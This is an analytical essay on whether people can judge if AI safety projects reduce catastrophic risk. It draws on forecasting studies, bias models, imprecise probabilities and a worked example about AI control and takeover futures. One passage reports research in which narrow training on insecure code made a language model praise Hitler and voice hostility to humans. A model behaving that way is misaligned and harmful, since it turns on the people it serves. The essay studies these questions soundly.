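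Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could tell how well each would do. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless. Experience can even strengthen a mistaken intuition. One early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A government could make the same mistake if it expected a rival to race for superintelligence, started a race itself, and then took the rival's response as proof that it had been right.

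Kahneman and Klein also stress that professionals are usually expert in only part of their work. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. An AI safety researcher learns within days whether a change to a model's training improved its test score, and after some years she may have very good instincts about such changes. But she never learns whether publishing the method made a catastrophe less likely, so any confidence she has about that doesn't come from practice.

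DiGiovanni argues that neither of his conditions holds for superintelligence. Nobody has watched a system more capable than its makers respond to attempts to control it. He adds that if AI speeds up technological change enough, predicting the next ten years may be like predicting the next hundred years in 1900. He sees no record of success, but rather a history of people discovering that they had misunderstood the large-scale effects of their actions.

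Some of the unfamiliar things he lists, such as dealings with civilisations elsewhere in the universe, matter for whether the whole future goes well but hardly affect whether a catastrophe happens. Many interventions also work through familiar steps before they reach unfamiliar ones. A campaigner may judge well whether a parliament will pass a law and whether companies will obey it, but not whether obeying it will restrain a superintelligence. Her judgment of the law's overall effect can be no better than her judgment of that last step.

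*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where our judgments stop being trustworthy. If a button's overall consequences were guaranteed to be catastrophic, anyone could see that pressing it would be wrong, even on the scale of the whole future. DiGiovanni can accept this, because he thinks the difference between sandwiches and superintelligence is one of degree. But he then has to show how bad human judgment gets as systems become less familiar, and the best place to start is with systems much simpler than AI.

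### Simple systems that people misjudge

In the beer distribution game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the business below and orders more from the one above (the factory brews its own). New beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order costs a dollar a week. The only change during the game comes after the fourth week, when customers go from buying four cases a week to buying eight.

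In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman analysed 11 games in which 44 players managed a simulated beer supply chain. The average team ran up costs of $2,028 in 36 weeks, about ten times the $204 that a simple, well-tuned ordering rule would have cost. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the average factory's production orders peaked at around 32. When stocks ran low, players kept ordering more. Sterman estimated that they took into account only about a third of the beer already on its way, so they had too much when it all arrived. Afterwards, most players wrongly blamed wild swings in customer demand.

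These people had feedback every week, but it came late and mixed up the effects of several earlier decisions. Anyone trying to influence AI development faces longer delays and more players, and has no equivalent of the customers' real orders to check at the end.

People can misjudge a system even when it has no delays. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) showed MIT graduate students a graph with one line for the number of customers entering a department store each minute and another for the number leaving, over 30 minutes. Around 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most people left. Fewer than half could say when the most people were *in* the store, and under a third could say when the fewest were. The number in the store rises for as long as more people enter than leave, so it peaks when the two lines cross.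 Many students instead picked the moment when the gap between the lines was widest. The errors persisted in further experiments with simpler graphs, other ways of presenting the data and more motivated participants.

People can easily make the same mistake about AI safety and assume that faster progress means fewer unsolved problems. Suppose AI development creates ten new safety problems a year, and researchers solved four last year and six this year. Their progress is faster, but the number of unsolved problems still grew by four this year.

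Both of these experiments have right answers that people could have worked out on paper. Choosing between interventions in the world is less clear-cut, and a large experiment on exercise resembles that kind of choice more closely. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to either a comparison group or one of 54 programmes, designed by thirty scientists, that used methods such as reminders and small rewards to encourage exercise. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people points worth a few cents for coming back after a missed workout.

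The researchers also asked public health professors, professionals in applied behavioural science and members of the public to predict how well programmes would work. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.02, effectively zero, and the professors and practitioners predicted poorly too. On average, forecasters overestimated the benefits by a factor of about nine.

Not all such studies have found this. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The correlation between the academics' average forecast and the results was close to 0.8. The incentives ranged from no extra pay to generous piece rates, whereas the gym programmes were mostly variations on sensible ideas. People seem able to tell a strong intervention from a weak one when the difference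 is large. Choosing between two respectable AI safety projects looks more like the gym case, except that the gym forecasters had a lifetime's experience of human behaviour, and no one has comparable experience of AI systems that don't exist yet.

### What people expected of AI

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The organisers rewarded persuasive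 arguments, but after four months of exchanging them, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were in. The organisers describe the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. This is the probability that they had given to what then happened:

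| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same progress in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so this is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters were too pessimistic about that progress but too optimistic about direct air capture. They expected it to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 (the superforecasters' median) or 0.60 million (the specialists'), and the true figure was 0.01 million. Nobody in 2022 could have corrected both errors by adjusting for a general tendency toward pessimism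 or optimism about technology.

Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, to about the level of the trend formula.

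The first three years of results don't help much in choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk. The correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk was close to zero, and the most accurate quarter did not consistently think extinction more or less likely than the rest did.

Forecasters in the tournament also answered an easier question than a funder faces, because they estimated the level of a risk and not how a project would change it. Someone could correctly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and have no idea whether a given law would lower it to 9.9% or raise it to 10.1%.

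There is less evidence on how well people predict the effects of interventions on AI systems. One case is the effect that Dubiński and colleagues studied, in which a small amount of training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in general. Betley and colleagues (2025), who first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment*, discovered it by accident. Before publishing, they showed other language model researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising, particularly the model's praise for Hitler and its hostility towards humans.

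The survey doesn't show how often such researchers are wrong, because Betley and colleagues ran it on a result that had already surprised them. Researchers rarely survey experts about experiments that come out as expected. A fairer test would collect predictions for every experiment a laboratory plans to run over a year. Any large AI company could do this cheaply.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Nobody can observe whether a safety project lowered the risk of catastrophe, so researchers sometimes measure whether experts agree with one another instead. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE*, which tests whether AI models can recognise good safety research. They used 92 pairs of research proposals, with experts' labels for the better proposal in each pair. They estimated that a human expert would match the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time, only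 about two standard errors above guessing on a test of this length.

It is tempting to read 77% as a measure of how good experts are at judging safety research, but agreement can't show that. Suppose two experts each have probability *q* of picking the proposal that would really reduce risk more, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77.

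This equation has two solutions, *q* = 87% and *q* = 13%, because two experts who are each right 87% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 13% of the time. The lower figure is hard to believe for experts who know which experiments are well designed. But if they share a mistaken assumption, such as underrating how much a kind of research speeds up AI, they could agree often and still do little better than chance on the question that matters.

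Disagreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate the experts' judgments can be overall. In 2023 Max Räuker and Michael Aird of the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a survey of people who work on AI governance or know the field well. They approached 229 people, and 107 replied. The respondents rated 53 intermediate goals for reducing existential risk. Some goals had wide support, but respondents disagreed about whether pursuing others would be valuable or harmful.

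If 70% of respondents think that a goal lowers the risk and 30% think it raises it, then at most 70% are right, and perhaps only 30%. Either figure is well below a neonatal nurse's accuracy. The respondents' intuitions would still be useful if the majority were usually right, but a survey can't establish that.

### Forecasters who beat chance

Gregory Lewis has made the best case for trusting such judgments anyway. He points out that geopolitics is also complicated and full of surprises, yet forecasters still beat chance at it, often with snap judgments. They estimate when a war will end without first listing every way it might. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Lewis argues that similar thinking should make our guesses about which actions are better at least "better than nothing".

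Forecasting skill of this kind is real. In the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, the organisers named about the top 2% of participants superforecasters each year. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Almost none would have done so if their results had been luck. The best of them in the second year, Doug Lorch, scored more than 60% better than the control group.

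These results are compatible with the failure of Tetlock's earlier experts, because the two studies covered different time spans. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project concerned events less than a year away, and the forecasters found out how they had done. Tetlock's experts were often predicting events many years ahead.

DiGiovanni answers Lewis in three ways. First, geopolitics depends on human motives and institutions that everyone has some experience of, while the effect of AI regulation may depend on how a new kind of mind behaves. Second, Lewis needs more than accuracy about single events. To say whether a campaign for safety tests reduces risk, one has to compare the chance that it prevents a takeover with the chance that it causes one. Both are tiny, and there is little evidence that people can estimate such probabilities well. Third, superforecasters' estimates of AI risk differ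 by several orders of magnitude even after long debate, which wouldn't happen if they could all judge the relevant mechanisms precisely.

Comparing small probabilities is harder than it may seem. Suppose a campaign for governments to test AI models could either prevent an AI takeover or cause one, and the chance of each is the product of four factors. For prevention, these include the chance that a government adopts the tests and the chance that the tests then catch a dangerous model. A good forecaster might typically estimate each factor to within a factor of two. If her errors are independent, her estimate of the ratio between benefit and harm is uncertain by a factor of 2^√8, or about seven. When she judges the benefit to be twice the harm, the chance that the benefit is actually larger is about 64%. When she judges it to be ten times the harm, the chance is about 88%.

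So good forecasters should be able to identify projects whose benefits are many times their likely harms, but will struggle with the rest. That is some comfort to Lewis, since 64% is better than chance. But it depends on the forecaster having thought of the main ways the campaign could go wrong, and on her errors being equally likely in either direction.

DiGiovanni's point about unfamiliar mechanisms can be taken too far, since unprecedented events happen every year and forecasters cope with most of them. The tournament results suggest that they cope less well with AI. The same people who comfortably beat the public overall gave an average probability of about 10% or 25% to the AI results that occurred, and those questions covered only test scores and a competition, no more than three years ahead. Forecasting skill carries over to AI to some extent, but nobody has shown that it extends to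 predicting how a policy would affect a superintelligence. To learn more, DiGiovanni suggests comparing how well different forecasting methods hold up in fields that vary in how often people have overturned their earlier conclusions.

### Learning from past reversals

DiGiovanni's other main argument is that people have often discovered a consideration that reversed their view of whether something was good, so they will probably discover more, and what looks helpful today may turn out to be harmful. One of his examples is early warnings about AI, which may have helped launch the companies now racing to build it. Another is the proposal, favoured by some strategists, for a single American government project to build advanced AI before China does. If China was never likely to win, such a project might mainly make a coup easier.

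In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question-and-answer session, the commenter Ben West asked for the clearest case, and DiGiovanni chose one from animal welfare. Persuading people to eat less beef may be worse for animals than it seems, because many of those people will eat chicken instead. It takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, and chickens usually live in worse conditions.

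This is a convincing reversal, and it is significant that the clearest example comes from outside AI. DiGiovanni's explanation is that people who work on the far future are usually so unsure to begin with that no discovery could take them from confidence in one direction to confidence in the other. He thinks a shift from leaning slightly one way to leaning slightly the other still counts as evidence. It does, but only weakly, since a person who leans only slightly should expect to change her mind fairly often.

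West was also not convinced that the reversals keep coming. He remembered that when he joined the effective altruism movement, people talked a lot about undiscovered considerations, but he thought that what they discuss now is mostly a more precise version of what they discussed in 2016. He had known about the chicken problem for years from a 2007 essay. If he is right, the field's large surprises may have come early, as its members worked through the obvious arguments. West allowed that they may instead be bad at this kind of research, or that the next big surprise may not have arrived yet.

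More basically, nobody has counted how often interventions that looked good turned out to be harmful. DiGiovanni's reversals are examples that he and others remembered, and a reversal makes a better story than a belief that turned out to be correct. Suppose 100 interventions looked good at first and ten later turned out to be harmful. If people remember 80% of the reversals and 5% of the confirmations, they will remember eight reversals and four or five confirmations. Nearly two-thirds of the cases they remember will be reversals, although the true rate was one in ten.

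There is also a bias in the other direction. An intervention counts as a success until somebody discovers the harm, and some harms take centuries to appear. Alchemists in medieval China are thought to have invented gunpowder while looking for an elixir of life, and for a long time nobody could have known what that would lead to.

*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of a leading medical journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. In 138 (38%) it held up, and the rest were inconclusive. Doctors had presumably tested the practices they doubted, so the rate for medicine as a whole is probably lower, and many of the failed practices were useless rather than harmful. But trained people had confidently used these practices on patients, with far more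 feedback than anyone gets in AI safety, so a high rate of reversal in AI safety would not be surprising.

Even a high rate of reversal doesn't by itself make the sign of an intervention a mystery. Suppose there are *n* considerations still to discover, and each has an independent probability *p* of reversing the verdict. The present verdict survives if the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of

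½ × [1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ].

If *p* is 10% and five considerations remain, the present verdict has a 66% chance of being right in the end. With 20 remaining, the chance is 50.6%. As long as *p* is below 50%, more remaining considerations bring the chance closer to 50% but never below it. *p* should be below 50%, because someone who thought the next consideration would probably reverse her verdict should already have changed it.

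So the induction is a good reason to be much less confident, and perhaps to care less about small differences between projects. But to conclude that nobody can say whether an intervention helps, DiGiovanni also needs the premise that the undiscovered considerations might lean to one side and that nobody knows which.

### Noise and bias

The distinction between noise (random errors in judgment) and bias (errors that lean in one direction) applies to all this evidence.

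Consider noise first. Suppose the true effects of safety projects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, where positive numbers mean a reduction in risk. A funder's judgment of each project equals its true effect plus random noise with a standard deviation of *σ*, so her judgments have a standard deviation of √(1 + *σ*²). If she rates a project one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of its true effect is her rating divided by 1 + *σ*², or 1/√(1 + *σ*²). The standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is *σ*/√(1 + *σ*²). The estimate divided by this standard deviation is 1/*σ*, so the probability that the project reduces risk is Φ(1/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

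| Noise, *σ* | Best estimate of the true effect | Probability that the project reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 51% |

The odds of 60 to 40 that Karnofsky thought reasonable for narrower goals correspond to noise four times as large as the real differences between projects, and odds of 51 to 49 correspond to noise 40 times as large. Even then, allowing for the noise shrinks the estimate without changing its sign, so a funder with nothing better to go on should still prefer the project she rates higher.

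Averaging many people's judgments can also reduce noise. If 100 people judge the same project and their errors are independent, averaging reduces a *σ* of 10 to 1. But in practice people read the same essays and make similar mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, averaging 100 judgments only reduces *σ* from 10 to about 7, and the probability that a highly rated project helps rises from 54% to 56%.

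This reassuring result assumes that the average project has no effect. If the average project raises risk by 0.15, at a *σ* of 10 the best estimate for a project one standard deviation above average is about −0.05, so the funder should expect it to do harm. The noisier her judgment, the more her conclusion depends on the average effect of safety projects, which remains unclear from the historical cases.

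Bias is harder to deal with than noise, as a study from the 1970s that Kahneman and Klein describe shows. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how he or she weighed the scores. On new patients, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no extra knowledge and were more accurate only because they applied the same weights every time, which removed the noise. The bias remained, because if a clinician gave too much weight to one part of the test, the formula did too.

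Suppose the funder's noise is small, with a *σ* of 1, but her judgment of a project may also be too high or too low by as much as 2, and she doesn't know which. She rates the project 1.41. If she has no bias, the project has an 84% chance of reducing risk. If she overrates it by 2, the corrected rating is −0.59 and the chance is 34%. If she underrates it by 2, the chance is 99%. Asking more people won't correct the bias if they share it, and neither will thinking for longer in the same way.

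A bias can make a harmful project look beneficial if it inflates the estimated benefits without equally inflating the estimated harms. People who plan a project are prone to this because they have thought hard about how it will help and may have thought little about how it could do harm. Other biases leave the sign unchanged. The gym forecasters overestimated the benefits about ninefold, but the actual benefits were still positive. A bias that raises the estimates for all safety projects equally doesn't affect the choice between them, though it can affect whether the best one seems better than nothing.

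That suggests that people overrate safety work. But they may also underrate it, because famous backfires are easier to recall than disasters that someone quietly prevented. DiGiovanni thinks people's intuitions may track something other than the truth, for example because the possibilities that occur to them are the ones they happen to find interesting. He doesn't claim to know whether this leads them to overrate or underrate safety work.

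If the funder treats her unknown bias as centred on zero, it becomes one more source of noise. With noise of 3 and a bias whose standard deviation is 4, the combined figure is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a project that she rates one standard deviation above average has a 58% chance of reducing risk. She can again judge the project more likely than not to reduce risk, but only by assuming that her intuition is as likely to overrate the project as to underrate it. None of the experiments on human judgment justify that assumption. If she instead keeps a range of possible biases, as she would with imprecise credences, the chance in the earlier example stays anywhere between 34% and 99%.

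## Must the direction of the effect be left open, or can a best guess settle it?

DiGiovanni thinks a funder who puts a project's chance of reducing risk anywhere between 34% and 99% shouldn't pick a number in the middle and act on it, because nothing in her evidence favours that number over the numbers near it. He also thinks almost everyone who tries to do good on a large scale is in the same position. If he is right, they can't say that working on AI safety is better than doing nothing, worse, or equally good.

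### The unawareness argument

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument so that critics could say exactly which part they reject. It concerns impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone their actions affect, wherever and whenever those beings live. The argument has three premises:

1. The normative premise: an impartial altruist needs more than a rule of thumb to prefer one action to another because of its consequences. She must expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every possible consequence of both actions, would give the preferred action the higher expected value.
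2. The conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting her idealised self to rate the action higher, lower or equal. The two actions are then incomparable.
3. The empirical premise: because of unawareness, people's understanding of the consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. When a commenter asked whether he meant this literally, DiGiovanni said it is probably true of any two actions at present, though much better evidence and theories might change that. He thinks people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, since those reasons don't depend on adding up consequences across the universe.

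The conceptual premise rules out both a precise expected value and a best guess that one action is better, even without a number attached. DiGiovanni is more comfortable defending the rejection of precise values, which philosophers have debated for decades. He admits to some confusion about best guesses and the normative premise, and expects criticism of those parts to be the most useful.

### Beliefs without a single number

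In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe a game in which players throw an oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B. They don't know how it will tumble. Under standard Bayesianism, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, a player should have a precise probability that the object will land on A. She might choose 50% because she has no reason to favour either side, but she would also say 50% for heads on an ordinary coin she had tossed ten thousand times. With imprecise credences, she can give the coin 50% and the object a range, such as 20% to 80%.

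In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), DiGiovanni applies this idea to whether a campaign for a pause in AI development lowers existential risk, not to whether it improves the whole future. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. But it might come while AI models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to be much use. Chips and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause, so that progress speeds up sharply when it ends. Careful developers might also obey the pause while reckless ones gain on them.

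Someone who has thought for a long time about whether a pause would lower the risk may find neither side stronger, yet not find them equally strong either. If forced to guess, she might say it would, but the guess would feel arbitrary. DiGiovanni would represent her beliefs with a set of probability distributions, each weighing the reasons in a way she can't rule out. He offers the pause only as an illustration and isn't confident that people should suspend judgment about it.

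To decide what to do, he uses a unanimity rule that philosophers call maximality. A person should prefer action A to action B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in her set. Suppose a pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points if it worked and raise it by two if it backfired. If the chance that it works is *p*, its expected effect on risk is

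−2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 4*p*.

If *p* could be anything from 35% to 80%, the expected effect ranges from +0.6 to −1.2 points. The distributions don't all give the same sign, so pausing and not pausing are incomparable. If the range were 55% to 80%, the effect would run from −0.2 to −1.2 points and the rule would favour the pause. An imprecise belief can still guide action if its whole range falls on one side of the break-even point.

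A small improvement to one of two equally good actions makes it the better one, but this need not happen if the actions are incomparable. Someone who thinks that a pause is exactly as likely to help as to harm should change her mind on the slightest new evidence. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter calling for a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures, gains another 6,000. This would be weak evidence that a pause is a good idea, and it might move the range from 35–80% to 36–81%. The expected effect would still run from +0.56 to −1.24 points, so the pause would remain incomparable with no pause. Research can fail to settle the matter for the same reason. If the answer depends on five questions and only two are tractable, answering those two may narrow the range but still leave the direction of the expected effect open.

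The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had used the same rule in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020). He argued that someone who cares about the whole long-run future may be unable to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. The malaria charity saves far more lives, but its indirect effects, including those on extinction risk, could be good or bad and could matter more than the lives saved.

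An obvious weakness of the unanimity rule is that a single distribution can block a comparison. Magnus Vinding raised this in one of the competition's prize-winning essays, according to Aldred and Tremlett. If the bottom of the range for the pause moves from 51% to 49%, the rule goes from favouring the pause to leaving the comparison undecided, though almost nothing has changed. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of the range are vague and somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

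It therefore matters which distributions belong in the set. A user posting on behalf of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, asked about this in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question-and-answer session. DiGiovanni replied that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities. He suggested starting as an ordinary Bayesian would and, wherever the choice among many distributions seems arbitrary, including them all. This is honest, but it makes his argument depend on a judgment much like the ones he distrusts. People who disagree about whether a pessimistic distribution is reasonable will also disagree about whether the direction of a project's effect is open, and he has no further test to settle the disagreement.

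### A worked example

DiGiovanni's most concrete case is AI control, a research programme that aims to prevent AI systems from causing disasters even if their goals are bad. He supposes that civilisation could soon become locked into one of four futures. AI systems might disempower humanity and spread through space, or relatively benevolent humans might do the spreading, or relatively malevolent ones. The fourth category is everything else, including wars that prevent anyone on Earth from colonising space. Assuming that the research affects which future arrives but not how good each one is, its effect on total value is

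Σ (change in the future's probability × the future's value),

where the sum runs over the four futures. Because they cover every possibility, the four changes in probability add up to zero.

He then tries different inputs. Each cell below multiplies a change in probability by a value, in arbitrary units:

| Assumption | AI takeover | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Everything else | Total |
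|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth a lot | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 2.0 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| A future under benevolent humans is worth little | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 0.2 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0.0 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes AI takeover less likely | −0.005 × 0.0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| The research makes AI takeover more likely | +0.005 × 0.0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |

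DiGiovanni guessed all of these inputs. He says he pulled them out of thin air, and that this is the point, because he doesn't think anyone has grounds for much narrower guesses.

In the first two rows, the research makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely. The total changes sign only because the value of a future under benevolent humans drops from 2.0 to 0.2, which is less than the 0.7 he gives to a future under AI. The probability of an existential catastrophe falls in both rows, by one point even if malevolent rule counts as a catastrophe and all the extra probability in "everything else" is extinction. Someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe can ignore the difference between these rows.

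She can't ignore the last two rows. They use the same values, but the research lowers the probability of an AI takeover by half a point in the first and raises it by half a point in the second. The extra takeovers in the second replace futures worth 0.5, so the total turns negative.

DiGiovanni also gives two cases in which the research makes a takeover 0.2 points less likely. In one, all of the 0.2 points go to a future under benevolent humans. In the other, a side effect moves 0.16 of them to "everything else", which he now values at −0.2, and the total falls from +0.0010 to −0.0003. If those 0.16 points are all extinctions in a great-power war, the probability of catastrophe still falls, but by only 0.04 points, and a slightly larger side effect would raise it.

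For someone who asks only about AI takeover, DiGiovanni's most important estimate is that the research changes the probability of takeover by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The +1 reflects familiar worries that the research speeds up AI progress, makes companies complacent and occupies researchers who would otherwise have done something more useful. An ordinary Bayesian might take the midpoint, −0.5, and conclude that the research helps. DiGiovanni rejects this because weighting the two ends equally is as arbitrary as any other weighting. The example's inputs are invented, so it shows what follows if a reasonable person can't rule out +1, but it doesn't show that +1 belongs in the range.

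### Do unknown effects cancel out?

If people have no idea what they have overlooked, perhaps they should treat unknown benefits and harms as equal and decide on the basis of what they know. Nate Soares takes roughly this view of forecasting. If he has no idea what the surprises will be and no reason to think they make an event more or less likely, he doesn't change his probability. DiGiovanni also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who says that the chance of harm "cancels out" against the chance of doing more good than expected. But MacAskill was talking about how actions change who is born in later centuries, which is a case of simple cluelessness, where even Greaves thinks the effects cancel.

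DiGiovanni answers that symmetry breaks as soon as somebody discovers a new consideration. In his 2025 essay he imagines a person who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then realises that the campaign might help hostile AI systems win human sympathy. To judge whether this should make her more pessimistic about the possibilities she still hasn't thought of, and by how much, she would need to know how likely she was to notice this danger if the undiscovered considerations were mostly good, and how likely if they were mostly bad. She has almost nothing to base either probability on.

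This reply may seem to prove too little, because someone could expect future discoveries to change her mind and still have no idea in which direction. Before a coin toss, for example, everyone knows that the result will soon end the symmetry between heads and tails, yet 50% is still the right probability. But the comparison holds only for a person who hasn't discovered anything yet. People who work on AI safety have already noticed many ways in which their work can help or backfire, and each of those discoveries is evidence about what they have missed.

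One commenter, Robi Rahman, welcomed this because people can correct an error when they have evidence about its direction. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests several directions at once. For example, people who like to act may think mostly of reasons for acting, while cautious people may think mostly of dangers. He considers an ambiguous correction very different from no correction.

The question posted for Claude made the best case for symmetry, using a coin puzzle that Mogensen had quoted from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone draws a coin from an urn. For every coin in the urn with a given chance of landing grey side up, there is another with the same chance of landing black side up. Nobody knows the drawn coin's bias, but the probability of grey should be exactly one half. DiGiovanni accepted this. He thinks the urn gives people a reason to treat the possibilities as symmetrical,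 but that they have a reason not to do so for unknown effects, because of his general arguments about how people come to notice some considerations and not others.

A follow-up question was how far those general arguments could widen the range, which matters more than whether the symmetry is perfect. Suppose a project's known effects lower the risk by *b* on balance, and its unknown effects could raise or lower it by up to *u*. The total reduction then lies between *b* − *u* and *b* + *u*, and its sign is open only if *u* is at least as large as *b*. If the known effects lower the risk by 0.3 points, the project is clearly beneficial when *u* is 0.1 points, but not when it is 0.5. DiGiovanni has good reasons to think that *u* isn't zero, but he needs the much stronger claim that it is larger than *b* for every project. For the risk of catastrophe, he supports that claim mostly with examples.

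### Does rationality require a number?

Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman defend precise probabilities because they think people who use them make better decisions. DiGiovanni asks what "better" means. If it means a higher average payoff over many decisions, someone has to choose which decisions to average over and how to weight them, and that already requires a precise distribution.

His reply works less well against Shulman's further claim that coarse probabilities lead to worse predictions, because researchers can score predictions against what happened. But they can't score a prediction about whether an AI safety project prevented a catastrophe.

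In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because anyone else can pass up free money. For example, someone might be offered two bets on whether a claim is true, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

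If the probability of the claim is *p*, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 40%. Anyone with a single probability therefore takes at least one of the bets. But for someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80%, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Under the unanimity rule, she may refuse each bet when it is offered, and so miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

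She could avoid this by remembering that she refused bet A and accepting bet B for that reason. The usual objection is that a bet she has already refused shouldn't affect whether the next one is worth taking. In his reply to arguments of this type, DiGiovanni rejects that principle, which he finds far less plausible than his own normative premise.

Even if Elga is right that everyone must have a single number for the probability, his argument does little to settle whether an intervention should be expected to raise or lower the risk, because it doesn't determine which number to have. One rational person could still put the chance that a pause lowers the risk at 45% and another at 55%. If the possible harm and benefit are equally large, the first should oppose the pause and the second should support it.

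Soares also thinks that because people have to choose something, they should turn their uncertainty into a bet as well as they can. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't create evidence. A person who can't say which of two jobs would lower existential risk more will still take one, but she may take it because she promised to or because she would enjoy it.

### Weak intuitions and everyday choices

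If Lewis is right that people's intuitions beat chance, even a weak intuition might seem enough to break a tie. DiGiovanni answers that an intuition is one piece of evidence among several, and that nobody knows how to weigh the rest.

An intuition can settle the direction of the effect if the other arguments couldn't outweigh it. Suppose a funder's intuition is that a project will help, and she trusts it enough to put the chance at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. If she can't say whether the arguments about how the project might work or backfire should multiply those odds by three or divide them by three, the odds could be anywhere from 1 to 2 up to 9 to 2. That is a probability between 33% and 82%, so she still can't say whether the project is more likely to help than not. But if the arguments could at worst multiply the odds by 0.8, the range becomes 55% to 82%, and even a weak intuition is enough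 to conclude that the project will probably help.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that the unawareness argument would make everyday choices impossible too. People deciding whether to change jobs or move to another city have no precise model of what will happen and are bound to have overlooked something, yet they seem able to decide well.

DiGiovanni agrees that everyday beliefs are imprecise but says that the imprecision usually doesn't affect the decision. He thinks it does once the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Suppose that a seat belt is a hundred times as likely to save a driver's life as to cost it. Even if that ratio is off by a factor of ten, wearing the belt is still well worth it. If an AI project is only twice as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, the same error could mean that the project is harmful on balance.

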